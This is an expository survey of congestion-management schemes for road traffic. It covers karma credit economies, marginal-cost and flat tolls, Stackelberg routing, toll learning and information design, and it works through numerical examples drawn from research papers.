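Total travel time across all drivers is the same under the toll and karma. If an urgent hour counts as three ordinary ones, Ana and Beth each spend 8 hours travelling over the four days without any scheme. The toll leaves Ana at 8 and brings Beth down to 4, for which she pays $72. Karma brings each of them down to 5. A daily lottery for the narrow road would bring each down to 6 on average, so karma saves the additional hour by giving each driver the road on her urgent days.

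Ana stays off the narrow road on an ordinary day because a credit will save her three times as much on an urgent one. But if she starts with 2 credits and has three urgent days in a row, she will have none left on the third.

The scheme depends on repetition. If a planner asked drivers on a single morning who was in a hurry, they would all say they were. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1980 theorem by Aanund Hylland on one-off decisions without money. Roughly, any rule that wastes nothing and gives people no reason to lie must amount to picking someone at random and giving her what she wants.

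Two days are enough to avoid this result. Suppose a fast lane has room for half the drivers, and each driver gets one token to use on either day. A place in the lane is worth 1 to her on an ordinary day and u on an urgent one, and the two kinds of day are equally likely. If her first day is ordinary, she can use her token and gain 1. But if the others use theirs on the first day only when it is urgent for them, she is sure of a place on the second day. That place is worth (1 + u)/2 on average, so she does better to wait. At worst, all the others wait too, and she has an even chance of a place. Waiting is then worth (1 + u)/4, which is still more than 1 if u is greater than 3.

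### Fixed prices

Salazar, Paccagnan and colleagues (2020), in *Urgency-aware Optimal Routing in Repeated Games through Artificial Currencies*, worked out the fixed-price version for two roads. If the planner wants a share x₁ of drivers on the fast road and x₂ on the slow one, the price p and the reward r must satisfy

p·x₁ = r·x₂,

because otherwise the total amount of karma would grow or shrink from day to day. Only the ratio of price to reward matters, since doubling every price and balance changes nothing. The planner can therefore set prices without knowing anything about drivers' urgency.

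In this model, a driver weights today's travel time by today's urgency, and travel time over the next week or so by her average urgency. She also wants to keep a certain reserve of credits. With a moderate balance, she does best to take the fast road whenever today is more urgent than average, however much time that road saves. If she has too few credits, she has to take the slow road. If she has more than she can use in a week, she starts to spend them on less urgent days too. Salazar and colleagues prove that traffic converges to the planner's target if some drivers stay at home each day and the fast road is always quicker.

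They also simulated a harder case with 1,000 drivers, in which the fast road can become as slow as the other. Without karma, 80% of the drivers take the fast road, 15% take the slow one and 5% stay at home. The planner wants 56% on the fast road and 39% on the slow one, so she charges drivers 10 credits for the fast road and gives them 14 for the slow one. Total travel time is then within about 0.1% of the minimum. Travel time weighted by urgency is 14% lower than if she had assigned the same traffic at random. In another case, where the planner wants an even split for reasons other than travel time, the reduction is 20%.

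The starting balance matters in the short run. Salazar and colleagues gave drivers far too many credits at first, and they drove as if there were no scheme until they had spent the excess. At the prices above, each person spends about 6 excess credits per day, so an excess of 100 would last more than two weeks.

More roads make the planner's task harder. Pedroso, Heemels and Salazar (2023), in *Urgency-aware Routing in Single Origin-destination Itineraries through Artificial Currencies*, computed prices for five parallel roads. Drivers spend between 13 and 79 credits to use four of the roads and receive 45 for taking the slowest. In simulation, the planner's cost came within 0.15% of the minimum, and travel time weighted by urgency was about 8% lower than with random assignment. This gain may be smaller partly because urgency varies less in their model. To find the prices, the planner has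 to know how urgency is distributed among drivers, which she doesn't need to know for two roads. Pedroso and colleagues also assume, rather than prove, that traffic settles into a single equilibrium.

### Bidding at the bottleneck

Drivers can also bid for the fast route. *CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) applied karma to Vickrey's bottleneck, where commuters choose when to travel. In its main example, 9,000 commuters pass a bottleneck that lets through 60 cars a minute, and the planner reserves a fifth of this capacity as a fast lane. Drivers bid karma to use the lane during a particular 15-minute interval. The highest bidders get in, up to the number that can pass without queuing, and everyone else uses the slow lane. At the end of each day, the planner shares the winning bids equally among all the drivers, including the winners.

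Commuters in this example have an urgency of 1 on 80% of days and 6 on the rest. At equilibrium, they mostly save karma on ordinary days and bid just enough to get in on urgent ones. The winning bid is highest at the time everyone wants to travel and falls steadily on either side of it. The optimal toll has the same shape. A planner would need to know drivers' values of time to calculate that toll, but the bids settle without this calculation.

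The average queuing time falls by 20% and the average travel cost by 30%, almost exactly as with the optimal toll on the same lane. Travel cost includes the inconvenience of arriving early or late, and weights each day by its urgency. Any method of filling the fast lane would cut queuing by 20%, because a fifth of the commuters no longer queue. By the model's formulas, a lottery for places would cut travel cost by only 10%. The other 20 percentage points come from giving the lane to drivers on their urgent days.

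To test the effect of income, Elokda and colleagues replaced these commuters with two groups whose values of time never change. The high-income group, a fifth of the commuters, values time six times as much as the low-income group. With the toll, the high-income group fills the fast lane, and the low-income group queues for 37 minutes on average, as it did before. With karma, both groups queue for about 30 minutes. Multiplying all of a driver's time values by six doesn't change how she ranks her own days, so she makes the same bids. But in this test no day is more urgent than another, so karma does no better than a lottery.

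Elokda and colleagues prove that if everyone wants to arrive at the same time, karma leaves every driver better off, on average over the long run, than having no scheme. A trip in the slow lane is no worse than it was before, and everyone gets to use the fast lane sometimes.

In a variant called CARMA+, commuters who travel at the edges of the rush hour get up to four times as much karma as those who travel in the middle. This spreads out the traffic in the slow lane too, and the average queue is 36% shorter than with the toll. Elokda and colleagues say CARMA+ outperforms optimal tolling, but the toll they compare it with applies to only a fifth of the bottleneck. A toll like Vickrey's on all of it would remove the queue.

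### A standard of fairness

In their 2025 paper, Elokda and colleagues propose judging such schemes by long-run Nash welfare, which is the product of all drivers' average gains compared with having no scheme. The best scheme has the largest product. In the four-day example, the toll without refunds saves Ana nothing and Beth 4 hours, for a product of 0. The lottery saves each of them 2 hours, for a product of 4, and karma saves each of them 3 hours, for a product of 9.

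Counting Beth's hours at four times the value of Ana's would multiply every product by 4 and leave the ranking unchanged. The standard therefore doesn't require anyone to decide whose time is worth more, and a driver can't benefit by exaggerating all their needs by the same factor.

Maximising the sum of the gains would not have this property. In a version of the bottleneck example, four groups have the same average urgency, but for some it varies more from day to day. Maximising the sum would never give the fast lane to people who are in the same moderate hurry every day, because enough others are always in a greater hurry. Maximising the product gives these people fewer places at the most popular times and more at other times.

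Elokda and colleagues prove that, with a large population of drivers who look far ahead, a karma equilibrium can achieve the largest product under a certain condition. The condition holds, for example, if places are so scarce that the best allocation gives drivers the fast lane only on their most urgent days. If it fails, the largest product may require giving some drivers more than an equal share of a fast road, whereas karma gives everyone an equal share in the long run. An equal share would be hard on a nurse who is in a hurry every day, although the planner could choose to give her more credits.

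### If drivers can sell their credits

Under a tradable credit scheme, the planner issues a fixed number of credits, each trip on a congested road uses some, and drivers may buy and sell them. *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (2025) cites several papers on such schemes, the earliest by Hai Yang and Xiaolei Wang in 2011. The number of credits caps the traffic, so the planner doesn't have to guess the right toll. However, because drivers can buy credits, income still affects who uses the congested road.

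Suppose the planner gives Ana and Beth two tradable credits each for the four days, and each trip on the narrow road requires one. The market price must be between $15 and $20. If it is $18, Ana sells both her credits to Beth for $36, and Beth takes the narrow road every day. A toll of $18 with equal refunds would have the same result.

By their own valuations, both women are better off with trading than with karma, so the product of their gains is larger too. Karma saves Ana an hour of urgent time, worth $30, while trading gives her $36. Beth saves time worth $120 with karma and $160 with trading, which leaves her $124 after paying for the extra credits. This seems to be the most serious argument against karma, and the income comparison in *CARMA* doesn't address it, because nobody in that comparison receives the toll revenue. One could defend the ban on trading by arguing that Ana would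 give up an urgent half-hour for $18 only because she is poor, or by doubting that a city would pay the refunds.

People can use money to get around some rations that are not for sale. Elokda and colleagues mention licence-plate rationing in China, which bars a car from the road on certain days and led wealthy drivers to buy additional cars.

### Delay and priority

A planner can also influence routes by making some drivers wait. Waiting at a barrier is like a toll that nobody receives, so a half-hour wait on Pigou's narrow road would split the traffic evenly, but every trip would still take an hour.

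Adding a delay to a route wastes no time if every driver then avoids that route. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* includes a version of Braess's network with congestion at the junctions as well as on the roads. Without intervention, 17% of drivers use the extra link and every trip takes about 2 units of time. If the planner delays only the cars on that route, by 0.2 units at each of the two junctions, nobody takes it and the trip time falls to 1.87 units.

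Delay can also be a transfer, if one driver's wait lets another go first. Suppose Pigou's two roads meet at a junction where cars wait 15 minutes on average, whatever order they go in. If they go in order of arrival, everyone takes the narrow road and each trip lasts 75 minutes. If cars from the wide road go first instead, and cars from the narrow road wait half an hour longer as a result, the traffic splits evenly. Drivers on the narrow road then spend 30 minutes driving and 30 waiting, while those on the wide road drive for an hour and don't wait. Everyone saves 15 minutes without any money changing hands.

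*Controlling Traffic without Tolls* proposes using priority this way at automated intersections. Each approaching car sends a request with a timestamp, and a roadside controller generally lets cars with earlier timestamps through first. The planner would shift the timestamps according to each car's route. In simulations of the Sioux Falls network, shifts of up to two minutes per junction closed 71% of the gap between equilibrium and optimum, and shifts of up to 30 seconds closed 51%, even after counting the added delays. Selfish routing wastes little time on this network, so the larger shifts reduced total travel time by only about 2.5%.

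The model may understate the benefit, because it doesn't count the time saved by drivers who move up in the queue. However, it also assumes that shifting a route's timestamps adds a constant to its travel time. Detailed traffic simulations supported this assumption for ten-second shifts at one junction, but it may not hold for two-minute shifts at many junctions.

### Routing some of the traffic

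A planner may be able to choose routes for some vehicles, such as a fleet of driverless taxis, while everyone else chooses freely. This is called Stackelberg routing, after an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first and the others respond. Suppose the planner controls a fifth of the traffic on Pigou's roads. If she splits it evenly between the two roads, as at the optimum, all the other drivers take the narrow road, and the total travel time is 0.91. If she sends it all along the wide road, the total falls to 0.84, which is 64% of the possible saving. If she controlled half the traffic, she could reach the optimum. Roughgarden proved in 2001 that on parallel roads, a planner who controls a share β of the traffic can keep the total to at most 1/β times the optimum. But the passengers in her vehicles get the slow trips, so she may have to compensate them with money or credits.

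### Hoarding, resale and occasional drivers

Karma is harder for drivers to use than a toll. Pedroso and colleagues object that daily bidding leads to decision fatigue, and that bidders never know in advance whether they will get the road. Fixed prices avoid both problems, although drivers still have to plan ahead. According to *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), how people might learn to bid well is an open question. In the 2025 paper, Elokda and colleagues suggest simple interfaces and software that bids on the driver's behalf.

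Hoarding is a problem when some drivers have little use for their credits. In one *CARMA* simulation, 2% of the commuters wanted to arrive before the rush began. They never needed to bid but got an equal share of the credits each day, so they tended to end up with all of them. The remedy is to cap balances. With a cap of three times the average, the scheme worked about as well as before.

A ban on sales would also be hard to enforce. In the four-day example, Beth would pay up to $20 for a credit that Ana would sell for anything above $15. Even if credits can't be transferred, Beth could pay someone to drive her car along the wide road and earn credits on her account. If the planner distributes karma by vehicle, she could register a second car to get a second share.

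It is also hard to decide how much karma newcomers and occasional drivers should have. The planner could treat people outside the scheme as having none, as Elokda and colleagues suggest, but then visitors could never use the fast lane. If every new account came with a starting balance, drivers who had run out of karma would have a reason to open another account. And if people received karma on days when they didn't travel, someone who drove once a month could outbid daily commuters.

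Karma has had very little practical use, and none on roads. Its best-known use is among food banks in the United States, which bid "shares" for donated food and get the shares back through a daily redistribution. According to Elokda and colleagues, this system has improved the flow of donations and won the trust of those involved. That success may not carry over to commuters, who would have to decide quickly each morning without the staff that food banks have to manage their bids.

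Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested the idea on 400 people recruited online. The participants played 50 rounds in groups of 20, starting with 9 credits each. In every round, the computer paired them at random and told each one privately how urgent her need was. The higher bidder won points equal to her urgency and paid her bid, and the group shared the payments. About 90% of the participants did better than they would have with random allocation, and most of the others had stopped playing.

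Participants' median gain was about 11 or 12%. This was only part of the possible benefit, since perfect sorting by urgency would have raised scores by a third in one version of the game and by half in another. Their main mistake was to bid too much when their need was low. A simpler game, in which they could bid either half their balance or nothing, worked at least as well. But the game took under an hour, and it didn't test whether commuters would save credits for weeks, find ways to sell them, or accept a slow trip because an earlier one had been fast.

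## How tolls perform when drivers are few, different or poorly known

The theorem that marginal-cost tolls produce the system optimum assumes a planner who knows every road's latency function and how drivers trade time against money. It also assumes that each driver is too small to affect anyone's delay. Vickrey's bottleneck model requires a toll that changes from minute to minute. No city meets all these conditions, and how much of the tolls' benefit remains depends on which one fails.

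### A few drivers who matter

Suppose first that the number of drivers is finite, as in the atomic version of a congestion game. A driver who joins x − 1 others on a road adds l(x) − l(x − 1) to each of their trips, so the marginal-cost toll is

(x − 1)·[l(x) − l(x − 1)].

On a road that takes x minutes with x cars, the toll is x − 1. A driver alone on a road pays nothing.

This toll can fail with only two drivers. They live in different houses, each with its own direct road to town. A two-link lane runs from the first house to the second, and another runs back. Every link takes x minutes when x cars use it. If both drivers take their direct roads, each trip takes 1 minute, for a total of 2 minutes.

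Now suppose that each driver takes the lane to the other's house and continues on the other's direct road. Each trip takes 3 minutes, for a total of 6. Without tolls, either driver would switch back to her own direct road, because the trip would take only 2 minutes even with both of them on it. With marginal-cost tolls, she would also pay the equivalent of 1 minute for the delay she causes the other driver. Her time and toll would then add up to 3 minutes either way, so she has no reason to switch, and the tolls have created a bad equilibrium beside the good one.

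The reason is that every selfish switch lowers a potential function, which equals the total travel time under marginal-cost tolls. Drivers therefore switch only when this lowers the total, and the system optimum is always an equilibrium. But drivers switch one at a time, and if only one returns to her direct road, her trip gets a minute shorter and the other driver's gets a minute longer, so the total stays at 6 minutes. It falls to 2 only when both return. With a continuum of drivers and convex x·l(x), drivers can't get stuck like this, because moving a little of the traffic towards the optimum always lowers the total.

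In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) calculate the worst price of anarchy over all atomic games with a given type of latency function. They distinguish local tolls, which depend only on that road's latency function, from global tolls, which may also depend on the rest of the network and on where everyone is going.

| Tolls | Affine latencies | Polynomials up to degree 4 |
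|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 267.64 |
| Marginal-cost | 3.00 | 391.00 |
| Best constant local tolls | 2.15 | 89.41 |
| Best local tolls | 2.012 | 55.452 |
| Global tolls | 2 | 52 |

Marginal-cost tolls give a worse guarantee than no tolls, and the two-driver example is their worst case with affine latencies. Other local tolls do almost as well as global ones. This is useful because a planner using global tolls might have to recalculate them whenever a driver changes her destination.

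To find the best local tolls, Paccagnan and colleagues solve one linear program for each power of x and combine the answers. For a latency of ax² + bx + c, the best constant local toll is simply 3a, which guarantees a price of anarchy of at most 5.33. Local tolls that vary with traffic can lower this only to 5.10. At degree 4, the best constant toll does noticeably worse than tolls that vary with traffic, but still much better than no toll.

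### Why a city mostly escapes

The bad equilibrium nearly disappears when a neighbourhood of many drivers replaces each of the two houses. With n drivers in each neighbourhood and a travel time of x/n minutes on every link, each driver causes 1/n as much delay as before, and the marginal-cost toll becomes (x − 1)/n. If n is greater than 1, everyone taking the long way round is no longer an equilibrium. In the worst equilibrium, one driver from each neighbourhood does so, and the price of anarchy is 1 + 2/n². This is 3 with one driver in each neighbourhood, 1.5 with two and 1.02 with ten.

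The figures in the table do not improve in this way, because the worst network changes with the number of drivers. Even with thousands of drivers, one can design a game in which each has a large effect on a few others. If the network stays fixed and each driver's effect shrinks towards zero, the equilibria approach those of the continuum model, where marginal-cost tolls are optimal. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) warns that this may take a very large number of drivers, and that a few vehicles can matter on the small roads of a city centre.

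Paccagnan and Gairing's main question was whether any other method could beat the best tolls when drivers are few. They start with a planner who can simply assign every driver's route. Even she faces a hard computation, since the number of possible assignments is enormous. They prove that it is NP-hard to guarantee a total within any factor smaller than

the largest value, over x = 1, 2, 3, …, of E[P·l(P)] / (x·l(x)),

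where P is a random number with a Poisson distribution and mean x. The ratio compares the cost of a random number of drivers on a road with the cost of exactly the average number. If l(x) = x, the mean of P² is x² + x, so the ratio is 1 + 1/x, which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2. For polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 4, the factor is 5, 15 and 52.

They then construct tolls that a computer can find efficiently and whose worst equilibrium comes as close to this factor as the planner likes. So unless P = NP, no efficient method has a better guarantee over all congestion games, whether it uses tolls, information or direct control. This limit applies to the worst case, and another method could do better on a particular network. The hardness proof also covers a broader class of games, in which the players' options need not be routes through a road network.

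On realistic roads the factor is close to 1, so the tolls guarantee a nearly optimal outcome. For a latency of ax + b, the factor is 1 + a/(a + b), where a/(a + b) is the share of a lone driver's travel time that comes from the congestion her own car causes. If this share is at most 1% on every road, the factor is at most 1.01. Paccagnan and Gairing also find factors close to 1 for the fourth-power formulas that engineers use on standard test networks such as Sioux Falls.

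### How firmly drivers hold to a bad equilibrium

In the two-driver example, both drivers are indifferent between the long way round and the direct road. Hill and colleagues found the same indifference in worst-case equilibria, both with and without local tolls. To measure how far drivers are from indifference, they add up what each driver would lose by moving alone to her route at the optimum, then divide by total travel time at the equilibrium. Their upper bound on the price of anarchy never rises as this ratio increases, and in their calculations it often falls. They conclude that the worst cases require fine-tuning and are therefore likely to be rare.

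The exact worst case may be rare, but cases close to it require less of a coincidence. Suppose one link in each lane takes 0.9x minutes instead of x. Each driver then spends 2.9 minutes going the long way round and would spend 3 if she switched, so she strictly prefers to stay. The price of anarchy is still 2.9. A planner could fix this cheaply by paying one driver slightly more than the value of a tenth of a minute to return to her direct road. The other would then return without being paid.

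A planner also cannot count on drivers' mistakes to eliminate bad equilibria. Game theorists call an equilibrium trembling-hand perfect if it can persist when every player occasionally chooses the wrong action by accident. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the price of anarchy of such equilibria can still grow extremely fast with the degree of the latency functions. These equilibria are far more efficient than others in some games, but not in general.

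### When the planner doesn't know what drivers will pay

When a continuum of drivers value time differently, the planner needs to know how those values are distributed to find the right tolls. Without that knowledge, marginal-cost tolls can make traffic worse.

In a version of Braess's network with 2 units of traffic, a narrow link carrying x units takes x hours, the wide links take 1.125 hours and the link across takes no time. A separate road from start to finish takes 3 hours. Without tolls, most drivers use the two old routes and the rest use the link across. Each narrow link carries 1.125 units, every trip takes 2.25 hours, and the total travel time is 4.5 hours.

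The planner now puts a marginal-cost toll on the narrow links, converting x hours into money at the rate at which half the drivers value their time. The other half value time eight times as highly, so the toll feels only an eighth as large to them. They all take the link across, which fills both narrow links to 1 unit and makes their trip 2 hours. For the rest, an old route would mean 1 hour on the narrow link, 1.125 hours on the wide link and a toll worth another hour, or 3.125 hours in all, so they take the 3-hour road instead. Total travel time rises from 4.5 to 5.

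The same tolls would have lowered the total to about 4.25 if all the drivers had been of the same type, whichever it was. Mixing the two types causes the damage because drivers who barely notice the toll keep the narrow links busy, which pushes the others onto a much longer road.

This network comes from a proof in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019). They show that any local toll that improves the worst case over all networks must increase total travel time on some network. The theorem assumes that the planner doesn't know how drivers' sensitivity to tolls is distributed, and that some drivers may care about money arbitrarily little.

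Their proof begins with networks where selfish drivers already reach the optimum, since a harmless toll must leave that traffic alone. Suppose, for example, that one route is a single link and the other consists of two links whose latencies add up to the same function. Traffic splits evenly, and this is optimal. To preserve the split, the tolls on the two links must add up to the toll on the single link. By working through several such networks, Brown and Marden rule out everything except tolls of the form

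κ₁·l(x) + κ₂·x·l'(x).

If κ₂ is zero, the toll is proportional to travel time, so drivers rank their routes as before and traffic doesn't change. If κ₂ is positive, the toll makes some version of the network above perform worse.

A cautious toll is safe on parallel roads and on several sets of parallel roads joined end to end. With κ₁ = 0, the planner must convert delay into money at the lowest value of time that any driver has. In the earlier example on Pigou's roads, 80% of the drivers valued an hour at $10 and 20% valued it at $40, so the planner would charge $10 times the traffic share x. Half the drivers would then take the narrow road, as at the optimum. If the two groups swapped sizes, the same toll would leave 80% of the drivers on the narrow road. Total travel time would be 0.84, compared with 0.75 at the optimum and 1 without a toll.

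Brown and Marden also give a formula for the worst case under such tolls. For parallel roads with affine latencies, and drivers whose values of time differ by up to a factor of four, the price of anarchy falls from 1.33 to 1.16. Constant tolls can increase total travel time on some sets of such roads, even when all drivers are identical, if the planner sets each toll from that road's latency function alone.

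For most cities, this theorem is a reason not to set each road's toll by a formula that ignores the rest of the network. A planner who knows the network can simulate a toll under different assumptions about drivers before introducing it. Brown and Marden acknowledge that many planners would know the network, but leave open how much this knowledge reduces the risk.

### Learning tolls from traffic

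A planner may also be unsure of the latency functions. The marginal-cost toll depends on the slope of a road's latency function. She can't infer that slope from a single day's traffic, but she can estimate it by changing the toll and observing how traffic responds.

With no toll on Pigou's narrow road, a planner sees every driver take it and spend an hour there. If she then charges a toll worth 0.2 hours, she sees 80% of drivers take it and spend 0.8 hours each. Travel time and the road's share of traffic both fall by 0.2, so the average slope between these points is 1. If the slope is also 1 at lower traffic, a toll of x hours, where x is the road's share of traffic, leads to the optimum. But she has no evidence yet about the slope at lower traffic, and may need more trials to find it.

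*Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2025) extends this idea to whole networks. In each round, the planner announces tolls that may vary with traffic, waits for drivers to reach equilibrium, and observes the traffic and travel time on every link. Adjusting tolls in whichever direction seems to reduce total travel time can fail, because that total may jump when a toll changes slightly and may have several local minima.

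The algorithm approximates each ideal toll with a series of straight segments. It makes every toll rise at least a little with traffic, so that there is only one equilibrium and it shifts gradually when the tolls change. It also has to explore, because if few drivers use a link under the current tolls, the planner learns nothing about how that link performs when busy. The algorithm therefore looks for tolls that bring traffic to a point where the planner can learn something new about at least one link from a small further change.

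To come within ε of the lowest total travel time, the planner needs on the order of

β·F²/ε

rounds, where F is the number of links and β limits how quickly the slope of a latency function can change. The formula measures total traffic as 1 and assumes that no link ever takes more than 1 unit of time. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, it gives 400 rounds for two links, whereas trying every combination of approximate tolls would take about 10⁴⁰⁰.

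For 100 links, though, the formula gives a million rounds, which would take more than 2,700 years at one a day. The formula is an upper bound that leaves out a constant factor, so an actual network might need far fewer rounds, but a city could not rely on the guarantee. Cui and colleagues also assume that demand and latencies stay constant, that drivers reach equilibrium after every change, and that all drivers weigh money against time in the same known way. For a single bottleneck, Vickrey suggested starting from the observed queue and adjusting the toll gradually, which has no such guarantee but is much easier to carry out.

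### Flat tolls

Most cities charge the same toll for hours at a time, although the ideal toll at a bottleneck changes continuously. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* measures how much they lose as a result. It uses Vickrey's bottleneck model, in which commuters' preferred times are spread evenly over a period, and adds only a train that anyone can take, with a fixed cost and no delays. The planner sets the toll to raise as much revenue as possible, which is an explicit aim of many real schemes.

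The earlier example had 6,000 commuters and a bottleneck that lets through 3,000 cars an hour. Queuing cost each commuter $20 an hour, being early $10 and being late $40. Suppose now that their preferred times are spread over one hour, and that the train costs each of them $8 more than a drive without congestion. Without a toll, the queue grows until waiting costs $8, and then some people switch to the train. The best flat toll is $8. Nobody is then willing to queue, so 3,000 people drive at the time they want and 3,000 take the train. The table includes the costs of queuing, of being early or late, and of taking the train instead of driving without congestion.

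| Policy | Total cost | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No toll | $42,000 | 0 |
| Flat toll of $8 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Lowest possible cost | $18,000 | – |
| Highest possible revenue | – | $27,000 |

The flat toll achieves three-quarters of the possible saving and 89% of the possible revenue, but it moves more people to the train than necessary. A toll that was lower near the start and end of rush hour would lead some of them to drive slightly early or late instead.

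In this model, the best flat toll always raises at least half as much revenue as the best time-varying toll, and at least two-thirds as much if the train is either only slightly worse than driving freely or very much worse. The reason is roughly geometric. Cars pass at a fixed rate, so the revenue from the best varying toll is proportional to the area under its graph, which is a trapezoid. The revenue from a flat toll corresponds to a rectangle, and the best rectangle covers at least half of the trapezoid.

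The flat toll also keeps total cost to at most twice the minimum if, without any toll, at least one commuter would take the train or be indifferent to it. In the example, this holds as long as the train costs no more than $16 extra. If the train is bad enough, everybody pays the flat toll that raises the most revenue, so the queue doesn't change. In that case, if the bottleneck can handle 90% of the rate at which people want to pass, a varying toll could remove the queue by moving trips only slightly, and the cost under the flat toll is 11 times the minimum, excluding the cost of driving on an empty road.

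These guarantees largely hold when demand and capacity vary unpredictably. A single flat toll set in advance still raises at least half the expected revenue of a toll that adapts to each day's conditions. The expected cost under the flat toll is at most twice the minimum if the condition on the train holds on every congested day.

A second model represents a whole city centre, where too many cars block junctions and reduce how many trips finish each hour. The varying toll that raises the most revenue keeps the number of cars at the level where the most trips finish each hour. Flat tolls are riskier here because they can let the number of cars rise past that level. They raise at least two-thirds of the maximum revenue, at no more than twice the minimum cost, only within a certain range of conditions.

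Flat tolls do better in numerical estimates than in these worst cases. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* applies the bottleneck model to the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland, and the city model to New York's congestion zone. Across plausible conditions, flat tolls raise about 80–90% of the maximum revenue, and total cost is at most 8–25% above the minimum. Under the conditions that best match the tolls now in force in the two places, flat tolls raise about 97% of the maximum revenue, and total cost is less than 1% above the minimum.

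These estimates come from calibrated models rather than traffic measured before and after the tolls. The models use the same costs of queuing and of being early or late for every driver, so the estimates omit any gain from a varying toll that sorts drivers by urgency. On the other hand, they also omit the cost of running such a toll and the trouble drivers would have keeping track of a changing price.

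## Whether information can replace tolls

On Pigou's two roads, information can't replace a toll at all. A half-hour toll on the narrow road produces the optimum, while advice does nothing, because drivers already know both roads. Making them uncertain about the traffic doesn't help either. If the planner privately advises a random number of drivers each morning to take the wide road, nobody knows how full the narrow road will be. But a driver who gets this advice knows that others got it too, so the narrow road will take less than the hour the wide road takes, and she ignores the advice.

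*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* cites a general theorem that, in nonatomic congestion games without uncertainty, private recommendations drivers are willing to follow lead to the same traffic as no recommendations. The paper contrasts this with Google Maps and Waze, which clearly influence drivers.

One reason for the difference may be that drivers ignore small savings. Wang and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games*, assume that a driver follows a recommendation unless she expects to save more than a certain amount of time by ignoring it. If that amount were six minutes on Pigou's roads, a planner could keep 10% of drivers on the wide road, for a total of 0.91. She could get an even split by advice alone only if drivers would accept losing half an hour.

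### Incident days with a toll

The comparison is closer on the incident-day roads. The slow road always takes an hour, and the fast road takes x hours on clear days and 1 + x hours on incident days, which are equally common. Suppose the planner can charge the same toll on the fast road every day. The table gives the toll in hours and excludes it from total travel time because it is a transfer.

| Policy | Share on fast road, clear day | Share on fast road, incident day | Average total time |
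|---|---|---|---|
| No toll, no information | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| No toll, full information | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No toll, best private advice | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.896 |
| Toll of 1/4, no information | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.9375 |
| Toll of 1/2, no information | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Toll of 1/2, full information | 0.50 | 0 | 0.875 |

The last policy, which combines full information with a toll of 1/2, reaches the system optimum, although neither part saves any time alone. Full information lowers the total on incident days from 1.25 to 1 by keeping drivers off the fast road. But it also draws everyone onto that road on clear days, which raises the total from 0.75 to 1, so the two effects cancel out. Adding the toll prevents the crowding on clear days and keeps the saving on incident days.

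The toll depends just as much on the information. If drivers can't tell clear days from incident days, the same share of them takes the fast road on both, although half should take it on clear days and none on incident days. The best toll is then 1/4, which achieves half of the possible saving.

If drivers don't get the toll money back, private advice is better for them than the combined policy. On an average day, the combined policy collects tolls worth 1/8 of an hour per driver, which equals the time it saves, so drivers are no better off. Private advice saves less time, but drivers pay no toll.

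### When the truth needs a toll

Without a toll, telling drivers the truth can also increase total travel time, even on two parallel roads. In *Information Signalling with Concurrent Monetary Incentives in Bayesian Congestion Games*, Ferguson, Brown and Marden describe a version of Pigou's example in which one road takes an hour and the other takes x hours when a share x of drivers use it. Drivers don't know which road is the congestible one, and each is equally likely to be. They therefore split evenly, which is optimal and gives a total of 3/4. If a public message makes them believe with probability q that the first road is the congestible one, a share q of them takes it and the total becomes q² − q + 1. This is lowest at q = 1/2, so any message that shifts their beliefs makes traffic worse, and telling them exactly which road is congestible raises the total to 1.

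Ferguson and colleagues prove that suitable tolls prevent information from raising average travel time on any network. The tolls must change with the message. After each message, the planner finds the best traffic pattern given what drivers now know and charges the expected marginal-cost toll at that pattern, which leads drivers to produce it. She could always have kept the pattern that was best without the message, so choosing a separate one for each message can't raise average travel time. By the same reasoning, more detailed messages never raise it, so she can tell drivers everything she knows.

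The theorem assumes that the operator observes the state exactly, that drivers share the same prior and update it correctly, and that they all respond to tolls in the same known way. Latency functions must be convex, and uncertainty may affect only their coefficients, such as the constant term or the slope.

A flat toll doesn't offer the same protection. In the example with the unidentified roads, the toll has to be on whichever road is congestible that day. If it stays on one road, the best total under full information is 0.875, which is worse than telling drivers nothing. A flat toll was enough on the incident-day roads only because nobody should use the fast road on incident days, when the toll has no further effect.

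In a numerical example, Ferguson and colleagues consider two roads on which delay rises with the square of traffic. The fixed part of one road's travel time and the congestion rate of the other are uncertain. The operator divides the possible values into a grid and tells drivers which cell contains the true values. As the grid gets finer, average travel time rises if there are no tolls and falls if there are.

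Disclosure without tolls can still be useful. In another of their examples, with four parallel roads and three possible states, telling drivers the true state cuts total travel time by 7.25%, and the best public signal cuts it by 8.67%. The combinations of signals and tolls reduce it further.

Sometimes information can reduce travel time when a toll can't. Suppose snow slows a mountain road but traffic never does. The drive takes half an hour on nine days in ten and 5.5 hours on the tenth, an average of one hour. The alternative road always takes one hour. A flat toll can't reduce average travel time, because both roads have the same average however drivers divide between them. If drivers know when it has snowed, they can take the alternative on those days, and the average trip takes 33 minutes.

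### What the planner must know and promise

A planner who uses information to steer drivers has to know the state of the roads. Suppose on the incident-day roads she mistakes one day in ten of each kind for the other, and drivers know this. The best private advice then gives an average total of 0.930, barely better than the 0.9375 from the flat toll without information. A toll of 1/2 combined with her imperfect announcements gives 0.900.

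With private advice, the planner is also tempted to break her promise on incident mornings. A toll of 1/2 with full disclosure removes this temptation, because telling the truth then produces the best traffic every day. But a planner who wanted revenue would be tempted to announce a clear day when there was an incident, because she could then send half the drivers through the toll.

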